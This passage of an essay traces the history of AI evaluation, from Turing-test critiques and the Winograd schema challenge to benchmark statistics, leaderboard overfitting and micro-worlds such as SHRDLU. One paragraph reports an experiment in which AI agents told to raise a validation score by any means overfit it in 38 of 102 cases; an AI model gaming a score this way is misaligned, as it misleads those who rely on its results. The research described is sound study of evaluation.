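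Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with an experiment. One of French's questions asked how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a glamorous actress, for an accountant in a comic film and for a child's teddy bear. Turney's program had no body, only a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For the teddy bear, it calculated

(pages with "teddy" and with "bear" near a word starting "Flu") / (pages with both "bear" and "teddy").

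This came to 421 / 508,833, or about 0.00083. The same method gave 4 / 21,682 for the accountant and 1 / 12,216 for the actress. Rescaled to run from 1 to 10, the three scores were 10, 2 and 1, the order French had expected. Turney had fixed the procedure before searching, so he couldn't adjust it to get the answer he wanted. But he had chosen the search terms himself, and the actress's score was based on a single page. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, disputed that counting which words appear together was enough. Turney still agreed with French that the test was too strong, since a truly alien intellect would fail it.

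More than a decade later, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) accepted that huge collections of data would let computers answer many questions they once couldn't. He still expected no machine to pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future. For example, a judge could tell both players to put their palms together, fold their middle fingers down until the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers. A person who tries this finds that the ring fingers won't separate. A machine might find that fact online, but French thought there were thousands of others like it. He recommended that people talk to computers without requiring them to pretend to be human.

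French's forecast has failed for imitation tests as researchers run them. It is harder to say whether it has failed for the test he had in mind, because judges in the recent experiments mostly made small talk, and none brought a list of polled answers. Turney's result suggests that text contains more traces of human experience than French first allowed. A modern version of French's test, with interrogators who prepared as he described, would settle much of this disagreement.

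### Extending human abilities

Hayes and Ford also questioned the purpose of a machine that could pass the test. They argued that there is already no shortage of humans, and they wanted machines that amplify thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscle.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) turned this into an economic argument. He distinguished automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which a machine lets the worker do something new. If employers still need people, those people can bargain for a share of what they produce. If machines can replace them, they depend on whoever controls the machines, and may lack the political power to change this. The "trap" is that people without power then have no way to improve their position.

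Brynjolfsson argued that copying human work also creates less value. He imagined that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots, tunics and bloodletting, and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from goods and services that did not exist at the time. He thought researchers, managers and governments nevertheless lean towards automation. Researchers find human skills convenient targets because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers find it easy to swap a machine into an existing process, and the US taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

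Gonçalves considers the distinction between augmenting and automating work too vague to support Brynjolfsson's argument. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the person who operated it and put several others out of work. Brynjolfsson offers Amazon as an example of reinventing the bookshop instead of automating its cashiers, and Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have. He would rather blame the way societies distribute the gains from automation than Turing's 1950 thought experiment. He has a point about causes, since employers had reasons to replace workers long before Turing, but Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power doesn't depend on Turing having caused the problem.

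The argument also applies to benchmarks that don't test imitation. A machine can take over a job without passing for a person, and a benchmark that treats beating humans as success may encourage this as much as an imitation test does. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, therefore call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object on the same grounds to the convention of calling a problem "solved" once a machine working alone outperforms people. They cite evidence that the most accurate system is not always the best teammate, because people may be unable to predict when it will make mistakes.

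Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software. Some would go to a developer alone, some to an AI system alone, and the rest to a developer and an AI system working at the same time or in turns. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether developers rejected the system's bad suggestions and accepted its good ones, and how well they coded afterwards without help.

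Tests with people are slow and expensive, and the results vary with the participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues propose using AI models in place of people in early rounds, though they concede that the models probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. They would also keep tests of the AI alone for basic screening and for systems such as driverless cars. These solo tests are especially necessary for judging autonomy, since a team may score well only because the human kept correcting the AI's mistakes.

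Konigsberg (*Beyond Behavior*, 2026) applies Block's objection to modern benchmarks, which also judge a system only by its output. Turing had defended his test by arguing that people judge each other by behaviour too. Konigsberg answers that people also know that other humans have bodies, brains and childhoods like their own, and have no such background knowledge about a machine.

### Replacing one test with several

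In January 2015 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan a "Turing Championship" made up of several contests. Eugene Goostman's supposed pass of the Turing test the year before had annoyed many of them. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and odd English, much as whimsy had helped Weintraub. Gary Marcus, one of the organisers, called it "a parlor trick" in Jia You's report for *Science* (2015).

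The proposals covered skills that conversation tests had neglected. Fei-Fei Li wanted machines to explain pictures, for example by noting that a coffee mug is half empty because someone drank from it. Charles Ortiz proposed that a machine and a human each operate a robot arm while talking about what they were doing. Barbara Grosz wanted to place computers in teams and see whether their partners noticed that they weren't human. Some of these tests still relied on imitation. In Ortiz's contest, a judge would rate how human the machine seemed. A special issue of *AI Magazine* followed. In their introduction, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) said that intelligence has many dimensions and that no single test could measure it. The issue's contributors suggested school exams, questions about films, building something from a bag of parts, and making scientific discoveries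 worthy of a Nobel Prize.

One of these contests, the Winograd schema challenge, took place the same year. Hector Levesque had proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped create the challenge.

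A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy. If "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random and ask what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50 per cent on average. So does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as picking the nearest noun, because the rule gives the same answer for both sentences and only one is right. People score about 95 per cent. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" also aims to exclude pairs that word associations could settle. For example, it rules out a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

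The six programs in the 2016 contest answered 60 preliminary pronoun questions, and the best scored 58 per cent. Most of the other teams had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones. There was no second contest, but researchers kept using the published schemas as a benchmark. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the full set was 57.1 per cent, in 2018. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the best score on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

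The change came from language models, which developers trained on huge amounts of text and often trained further on similar pronoun problems. Roughly, such a model can put each noun in place of the pronoun and choose the one that makes the sentence more probable.

Several people had expected this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques for one narrow puzzle and no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student would probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

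The questions had also been easier than they looked. Other researchers found that simple word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. When another group tightened the scoring and corrected for such clues and for what models might have picked up in training, existing models scored significantly lower. Marking an answer was as easy as Levesque had promised, but it was hard to show that a question required common sense. Good questions were also hard to write, and Davis managed about three an hour.

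The Winograd Schema Challenge avoided the main faults of the Loebner contest because it had no gullible judges, required no deception and gave partial credit. It still had a problem of construct validity. At a conference in 2012, a researcher asked its designers whether they would consider a system intelligent if all they knew about it was that it had passed their test. Ten years later, Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas did not even show general commonsense reasoning ability.

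## The case for narrow tasks with a score

The Winograd schema challenge turned out to be a poor test of common sense, but researchers could use its scores to see how quickly their systems were improving. They had no comparable way to measure progress with Turing's game. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) gives this as one reason language researchers turned to benchmarks, which supply training data and a score that can rise in small steps.

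A narrow task also makes failures easier to trace. If a speech recogniser gets more words wrong after a change to how it filters background noise, the engineers know which change to undo. When a program sounds odd in open conversation, the fault may be almost anywhere. But each score covers very little, and critics doubt that many small advances will add up to a broadly capable machine.

### Glamour and deceit

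In 1966 a US government advisory committee led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. Three years later Pierce accused the speech recognition field of glamour and deceit, and compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In *Emerging trends*, the language researcher Kenneth Church (2017) blamed these criticisms for a funding winter in both fields.

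Researchers had also hurt their own credibility. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe a "pyramid system" in which each grant proposal promised more than the last, and researchers declared the promised problems solved at the end of each project. In 1988 Church presented a program for part-of-speech tagging, which is labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. People had told him that others had already solved this problem and the rest of grammar. He was scared to present such a modest topic, but the audience liked seeing a program that worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

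By then Charles Wayne of DARPA had restarted US funding for speech and language research by insisting on evaluation. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, whom they cite, neither side liked the idea at first. Government buyers repeated Pierce's jibe that nobody can turn water into gasoline, whatever they measure. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. Records at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, describe a first round of speech recognition tests in March 1987 and four more by October 1989.

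Liberman thought the idea prevailed because it worked. Funders could start a project without fear of glamour and deceit, and keep funding it because they could see error rates fall. The researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, keeping whatever raised the score and dropping the rest. Some groups joined without funding because they valued the exchange of ideas. According to an abstract for a 2011 talk at the AAAS, the main US general science society, an attempt to guard against fraud had become an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to communicate, and its most important effect may have been to lower barriers to entry.

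These accounts come from people who took part and benefited, and there is no similar field without evaluation to compare against. Computers also became far faster over the same decades. But the change in researchers' habits is hard to dispute. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s and standard ten years later. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same change across machine learning, where a tool for funding decisions became the main way to justify a new method.

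### How the common task method works

Each step of the method guards against a particular way of fooling sponsors, rivals or oneself:

1. The organiser fixes the task and the metric before anyone starts. Teams then can't pick a flattering measure after seeing their results.
2. Every team receives the same training data. Otherwise a team with better recordings might mistake an advantage in data for an advantage in method. Newcomers also avoid the cost of collecting their own.
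3. The organiser hides the test set, so teams can't memorise the answers or adjust their programs to suit particular questions.
4. A neutral party does the scoring. In the DARPA programmes this was the US standards agency. Nobody marks their own work, and nobody calculates the metric in a slightly different way from everyone else.
5. Teams meet to explain what they did, then start again with fresh test material. Sponsors can see whether progress continues, and a weaker team can copy what worked.

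The method doesn't correct for a badly chosen metric. Church and Hestness give the example of a program that scored about 50 per cent at labelling objects in photographs. They thought it did better than that, because the official answers allowed only one label for each object. If the answer was "hat", the program got no credit for "baseball cap". In part-of-speech tagging, programs' labels match human labels about as often as human labellers agree with one another. The metric therefore can't distinguish a reasonable difference of opinion from a blunder that no person would make. Church and Hestness suggest sending only the disagreements to human judges, which costs much less than checking every answer.

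Teams can also push a metric so hard that it stops measuring what they care about. In 2002, researchers introduced BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with translations by people. A computer can calculate BLEU in moments, so teams soon had software adjusting their systems automatically to raise it. Church and Hestness report that this worked remarkably well, though one might have expected the software to find terrible translations that happened to score well. They worry more about research papers, which they say increasingly offer better numbers and less insight into why a method works.

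### Donoho's explanation for machine learning's progress

The statistician David Donoho (2017) called the common task method, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he widened the claim to three practices, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data, share code that lets anyone rerun the whole analysis exactly, and compete in public challenges. These challenges resemble the common task method and, in a definition quoted by 2i2c, include a public leaderboard.

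The practices matter most in combination. Suppose a team reports that a new training method raises accuracy by two points, and shares its code and data. A student can download them, confirm the gain, change one component and know within days whether the change helped. Without the code, she might spend months rebuilding the system, and if her version scored lower, she wouldn't know whether the original claim was wrong or she had made a mistake. She also needs the shared metric to tell whether her version is better. Donoho argues that these practices produced the surprising progress in AI, and that any field that adopts them will progress faster.

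Protein science gives him some support. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold had shown its accuracy in CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls this the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research. But protein folding suits the method unusually well, because judges can compare each prediction with a measured structure. A historian explaining the causes of a war has no equivalent measurement to check the explanation against. Donoho's article drew 16 published discussions, which are listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). Juliana Freire asks in the title of hers whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

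It is also hard to separate Donoho's cause from the enormous growth in computing power, data and money that machine learning saw during the same years. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks drove progress, but calls this a hindsight observation more than a scientific lesson. Donoho convincingly explains how improvements spread so fast, but it is unclear how much of the progress would have come from bigger computers alone.

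### Cohen's criteria for a good challenge

A well-run contest can still waste time if the task is bad. In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen asked what makes a good task. He considered Turing's test a goal more than a test, for much the same reasons as Shieber and Whitby. He had once asked a program entered in the Loebner Prize whether its nose was between its mouth and its eyes, and it replied that it couldn't tell him.

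One of Cohen's alternatives was "Handy Andy", named after a student in a news report who wrote other people's term papers for money. A program would have to produce a five-page report on any subject. Cohen wanted a challenge to be only slightly out of reach, and search engines and summarising programs could already produce crude reports. In the first year a program might paste together pieces of web pages, but later contests would demand better comprehension and some original writing. He wanted entrants to share their technology so that a newcomer could start with the previous year's best program.

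The scoring should be diagnostic, showing a team exactly what went wrong. It should also be quick and, if possible, automatic, so that organisers could repeat the challenge every few weeks or months. Students should be able to find the resources to enter. Finally, Cohen asked for "ample rope". Five pages give a program enough room to make telling mistakes, such as contradicting itself or misunderstanding the question. The Winograd schema challenge was cheap and easy to mark but far too short by this standard. An answer such as "the suitcase" reveals almost nothing about how the program reached it, which helps to explain why nobody could tell common sense from word association.

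Some of the criteria conflict. Five-page reports are much harder to mark automatically than one-word answers. Cohen also wanted organisers to change the rules about as often as they held the contest, which makes it hard to compare scores from one year to the next. Hardt's research group studied a related idea, the dynamic benchmark, in which organisers keep adding questions that current systems get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. The proof doesn't cover every way of changing the rules, but it suggests that making a test harder whenever systems improve doesn't guarantee further improvement.

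### Can narrow tasks lead to broad ability?

Cohen's criteria would suit many narrow benchmarks, but he doubted that such benchmarks would ever produce breadth. He accepted that dividing a problem into parts and solving each one well, the usual strategy, had succeeded in many sciences, but he thought it a poor strategy for AI. He was unimpressed by a program that played chess brilliantly, and would have called one that played any two-player strategy game badly "a good start". He observed that children do many things poorly but are complete agents from the beginning and get better at all of them. He wanted AI research to develop the same way, as robot soccer had by fielding whole teams from its first years. He therefore thought a challenge should require universal coverage and tolerate poor performance.

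The Wright brothers' success supports solving a problem one part at a time, but they could list the parts of their problem, which nobody can yet do for intelligence. After half a century of AI research, Cohen saw little reason to think that a program that did very well in a few subjects would develop into one that could handle all of them.

Language models are the obvious objection to this argument. Church and Hestness anticipated the change in 2019, when developers had begun to train one large model at great expense and then adapt it to many tasks. They compared this with computer chips, where general-purpose designs usually beat specialised ones because they sell in larger numbers, which pays for faster improvement. Today's models can write a five-page report on almost anything, so Handy Andy is no longer out of reach.

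Language models also grew out of narrow tasks with scores. A language model's main training score is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The transformer, the design behind most of these models, first showed strong results in 2017 on translation benchmarks scored with BLEU. So Cohen was wrong if he meant that chasing a narrow score could never lead to broad ability.

But developers trained a single system on text on all kinds of subjects, rather than joining separate programs for grammar, facts and reasoning. The early versions did many things badly, much as Cohen had recommended. Next-word prediction is also an unusual narrow task. Unlike stacking blocks, it can require knowledge of many subjects, because the text may be a recipe, a proof or a quarrel. The success of language models is therefore good evidence that a simple score can guide research towards breadth, but weak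 evidence that solving enough separate small tasks will do so.

### How many systems can share one test set?

Thousands of systems may compete on the same test set, and some will get lucky. The mathematics of random sampling gives a limit on how far luck can mislead. Call a system's true accuracy the share of items it would get right if it could answer every item the organisers might have drawn from the same source. Its measured accuracy is the share it gets right on the *n* items they did draw. If the organisers drew them independently and at random, and the developers fixed the system without seeing them, then a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the two differing by more than *t* is at most

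2e^(−2nt²).

For *k* systems, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than *t* is at most *k* times as large, or 2ke^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

t = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − *d*, all *k* measured accuracies lie within *t* of their true values. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state the general form of this result in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

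ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs. For 1,000 systems and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives √(ln(40,000) / 100,000), or about 0.0103, so all 1,000 scores are probably within about 1 percentage point of the truth. The number of systems matters little because it appears inside a logarithm: the margin would be 0.6 points for a single system and 1.3 points for a million. The number of photographs matters much more. With only 200, as in the invented benchmark of toy-block towers, the margin for a single program is nearly 10 points, and its score of 85 per cent could easily reflect a true accuracy of 80.

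The formula applies to new items only if they come from the same source as the test. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's gap", named after their colleague Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better in academic contests than on the work their sponsors needed. One reason is that people's language keeps changing, so future users will say things that no test set collected today could include, however large it is.

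### When teams learn from their scores

The formula also assumes that developers fixed all *k* systems in advance, which they rarely do. A team submits a system, sees its score, changes something and submits again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the first such change makes the system depend on the test data, and that the score may then keep rising while true performance stays the same. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent this, because each score reveals a little about them.

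*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows the danger. A team could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would score close to 50 per cent, typically missing it by about 0.2 points. The team would keep every set that scored above 50 and reverse every answer in the sets that scored below, making all 1,000 slightly better than chance on this test. Taking a majority vote on each question would then combine these small advantages into a score of about 54.5 per cent, although the team would have learned nothing that helps with a new question.

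Suppose a team hears only whether each submission beat the last. Each answer doubles the number of systems the team might build next, so after *k* answers there are 2^k possibilities. To hold in the worst case, the margin must cover all of them, so 2^k replaces *k* in the formula. Because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to *k*, the margin grows like √(k/n). For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 items, √(k/n) is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points, compared with 1 point for systems fixed in advance. The exact figure depends on how much each answer reveals. It is about 8 points with yes-or-no answers and can be much higher with detailed scores.

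A margin of 14 points would make most leaderboards worthless, since the leading systems often differ by less than one point. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Benjamin Recht accept that reusing test data appears to invalidate the usual statistical guarantee. Hardt says benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", even though machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet against statisticians' advice to keep them in a vault.

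### Why practice beats the worst case

New test sets for well-known image benchmarks have since shown little harm from reusing the old ones, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of such harm in over a hundred online competitions. Hardt adds that systems usually keep their ranking when the dataset changes, although their accuracy figures shift. He and others have offered several explanations for why reuse does much less harm than it could in the worst case.

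Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers ignore most of the feedback they get. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. A team that submits 1,000 systems may see only a handful of updates, so it learns little about the test, and there are far fewer possible sequences of feedback it could respond to. Up to constant factors, such a leaderboard needs no more test items than one for systems fixed in advance. Researchers who pay attention only to convincing new records limit their own feedback in a similar way.

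Another explanation is that competing systems make many of the same mistakes, as Horia Mania, Hardt and their colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). If a test contains too many easy photographs, all the systems score higher and their ranking stays the same. Shared mistakes also reduce the effect of chance. Suppose two equally good systems are tested on 50,000 items, and on 5 per cent of them one is right and the other wrong. Chance will typically separate their scores by about 0.1 percentage points. If their mistakes were unrelated and each was right 75 per cent of the time, the typical gap would be nearly three times as large. This helps to explain why rankings are more dependable than scores.

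Having more possible answers also makes a score harder to inflate. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Hardt, 2019) showed that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. ImageNet's competition used 1,000 categories, so a random guess is right once in a thousand times, and an attacker who submits random answers learns much less than on a yes-or-no test.

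Bertran and colleagues tested a fourth explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A team may see thousands of scores, but it often keeps just a short recipe, such as a familiar type of network with a certain training schedule. Few short recipes exist, so the formula has few systems to cover. The researchers used AI agents because, unlike people, agents can start with no memory of earlier work. One agent tried to build the best possible model using scores on a validation set, the data developers use to compare versions. A second agent compressed its method into a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent had to rebuild the model from only this message, the training data and some starter code.

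Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, messages of 32 tokens were largely enough to match the original performance. In one language-modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8. In another version of the experiment, the first agent learned only whether each attempt had set a new record, and it did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

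They then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to raise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the resulting model did more than 10 per cent better on the validation data than on fresh data. Those false gains disappeared when another agent tried to rebuild the model from a short message, as the explanation predicts. The experiment is good evidence about AI agents but less direct evidence about people. The agents also already knew a lot about machine learning, some of it presumably from decades of published benchmark results, so a short message may draw on more past testing than its length suggests.

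### Several ways to be best

Most of this reassurance comes from benchmarks with one score. Tests of general-purpose models usually combine many tasks, and users may care about different ones. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed that this weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation. On a leaderboard with a single score, a submission reveals information only if it sets a new record. If users can weight ten tasks as they like, a system that is mediocre overall may still be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions produce useful feedback.

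For a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of tasks is proportional to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, even for the best possible leaderboard. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. These figures leave out constants, but they show how much faster the required test set can grow.

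Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. Each submission answered every question with one of two existing models, picked at random for that question. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the promising ones into a final system. The leaderboard was misleading if this system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. That happened in 95 per cent of trials, on average, when the leaderboard revealed task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. When it revealed only new overall records, the average was 49 per cent, but the rate was below 1 per cent on one benchmark and 76 per cent on another.

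No honest team submits 32,768 random systems, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Hardt describes a difficulty that can arise without an attacker. Combining many tasks into one ranking resembles combining votes in an election, and adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models. None of these formulas account for contamination either. Organisers could protect the test set by offering fewer comparisons, but some users then couldn't compare models on the tasks they care about.

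## The case for toy tasks

Good statistics can help an organiser judge how far to trust a leaderboard, but not choose which task to put on it. Researchers have often chosen toy tasks. Simplification is an experimental method, which is a better defence of that choice than the reason critics tend to assume, that real tasks were too hard or too expensive. For example, a physicist studying gravity may drop objects in a vacuum, although almost nothing on Earth falls that way.

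### Micro-worlds

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran an AI laboratory at MIT, defended toy tasks with the example of an engineer analysing a physical system. She first pretends that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. Her equations give an absurd answer, infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. She keeps the answer because she knows from experience that the real system probably has a resonance near that frequency. She then adds damping to the model and studies only that range of frequencies. Minsky and Papert called each simplified model a micro-world, a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be false of the real world.

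They said AI needed such models because programs hardly approached the competence of a small child when a problem required some understanding of space, time or people's desires, even though they were already quite advanced by human standards at puzzles and games.

In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Minsky and Papert planned to build models of real situations, each a "small but complete" problem-solving system, and eventually to combine them. They wanted each system to be complete because they thought common sense depends on some kinds of knowledge directing the use of others. Researchers can't study this with a program that handles only the grammar of newspaper articles. When it misreads a sentence, they may not be able to tell whether the grammar is wrong or the program lacks a fact that every reader knows. In a complete micro-world, the researchers have supplied all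 the facts, so they can see how grammar, reasoning and planning work together. Minsky and Papert also thought that a young science learns most by understanding a few problems deeply.

### A conversation about blocks

The best-known micro-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It held typed conversations about toy blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved them around a table with a simulated arm. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) explained that SHRDLU had no camera or physical arm. It worked from a list of symbolic facts, such as that block B1 is red and supports pyramid B2, which gave every object's colour, shape, size and position from the start. Other researchers used the blocks world to study planning.

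In one exchange, the arm was holding a big red block when the user told SHRDLU to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and "put it into the box". The program had to work out that "the one" meant a block, look up which block the arm was holding, and compare heights to find a taller one, which was blue. Because "it" could mean either block, SHRDLU told the user it had assumed the word meant the blue one. It also needed a plan, because the arm was full. Its procedure for grasping an object checks whether the arm is holding something else and, if so, sets a goal of getting rid of it. So SHRDLU put down the red block, picked up the blue one and placed it in the box.

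Winograd argued that he could study such general issues only because he had made the subject so small. Two other exchanges support him. There were three pyramids in the scene, so when the user asked SHRDLU to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which one. Shortly afterwards, SHRDLU mentioned a blue pyramid in an answer, and the user asked what was supporting "the pyramid". This time SHRDLU answered. There were still three pyramids, so the preceding conversation must have made the difference. When people talk face to face, gestures, tone and shared knowledge may all change too, and it is much harder to tell which one settled the meaning.

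Winograd warned that impressive output can be deceptive, because a programmer may have chosen a problem that a special trick can solve. He gave ELIZA as an example, and tried to avoid this in his own program, SHRDLU, by covering many aspects of language at once. But his published dialogue was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often SHRDLU would have coped with requests from strangers.

### Fruit flies and racing flies

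John McCarthy, another founder of AI, defended toy problems by comparing them to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he credited the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI. Flies are less useful than elephants, but a geneticist can keep thousands of them in a bottle, feed them cheaply and breed a new generation in two weeks. In a draft abstract, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he complained that people often told AI researchers to concentrate on industrial or military problems, although many promised applications depended on scientific questions that nobody had yet formulated properly.

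Geneticists can learn about elephants from fruit flies because both inherit traits through genes. Chess can teach researchers about intelligence only if playing it involves mechanisms that other kinds of thinking also need. In *AI as Sport* (1997), published a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy imagined that geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He believed that human chess players used these shared mechanisms, but that the best programs had stopped using them.

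McCarthy named the mechanisms that programmers had neglected. Early chess programs, like people, examined only promising moves. Programmers dropped this approach around 1969 because the programs sometimes missed good moves, and computers had become fast enough to check all 40 or so possible moves. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, whereas later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions and think about each in turn. McCarthy expected that people would play almost as well as usual on a board 32 squares wide, while the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

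McCarthy had also seen a test stop working. In 1974 the researcher Hans Berliner used a chess endgame position to show that programs needed an overall strategy. In 1989 McCarthy had several programs try it, and all of them solved it within 20 seconds by brute force. A person solves it by seeing that the king can walk around the pawns. Computers had become fast enough to solve the position without a strategy, so it no longer tested for one.

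McCarthy objected to tournaments scoring programs only on wins, because more computing power could produce wins. He proposed strict limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a deeper objection, that a micro-world isn't a small part of the real world at all. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, calls micro-worlds "isolated meaningless domains". It distinguishes a "universe", which is a set of related facts, from a "world", such as business or the theatre. A world is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices, and it makes sense only to people who already share the everyday world. Physicists can study simple systems separately and then combine their models, but the brothers argued that nobody can do this with everyday understanding, because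 each part already depends on the whole.

For example, a user could tell SHRDLU that she owned the blue pyramid, and it would then answer questions about what she owned. But in SHRDLU, ownership was only a label on an object, with no connection to lending, stealing or envy. Minsky and Papert had discussed a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To see that Janet wants the ball, a reader has to understand bargaining, which involves pretending, wanting and some idea of how much a child values sweets and toys. Minsky and Papert admitted that the list of necessary knowledge looks endless at first, but insisted that it is only large, and guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough.

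Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that common sense consists of statements. A child who plays with liquids every day may learn how they typically behave without any theory of liquids. If so, adding more statements to a program won't give it common sense.

The early replies to Dreyfus were poor. Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, attacked the quality of Dreyfus's arguments and said that a taxi driver or his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same conclusions just as firmly. The essay was a reply to Dreyfus's earlier papers, but Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, later conceded that the field's responses had "simply not engaged this issue".

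The engineer's story suggests a better reply. Her frictionless model isn't part of the real system either, and she doesn't try to join it to other models. She uses it to find out where to look, then replaces it. Geneticists likewise learn from flies without treating them as parts of larger animals. This is a good defence of toy tasks as experiments, but accepting it means giving up on joining micro-worlds together.

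The plan to knit micro-worlds together has fared badly. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Winograd himself "lost faith" in AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded that researchers should build robots in real surroundings from the start. Language models eventually acquired much everyday knowledge by learning patterns from text, an approach much closer to the neural networks the brothers favoured than to hand-built micro-worlds.

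### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote a program for puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?", where the letters stand for drawings of shapes. The program described how A had changed into B, applied the same change to C and chose the answer that fitted best. Minsky and Papert reported that it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. But it could only solve puzzles of this kind, and it didn't improve with practice.

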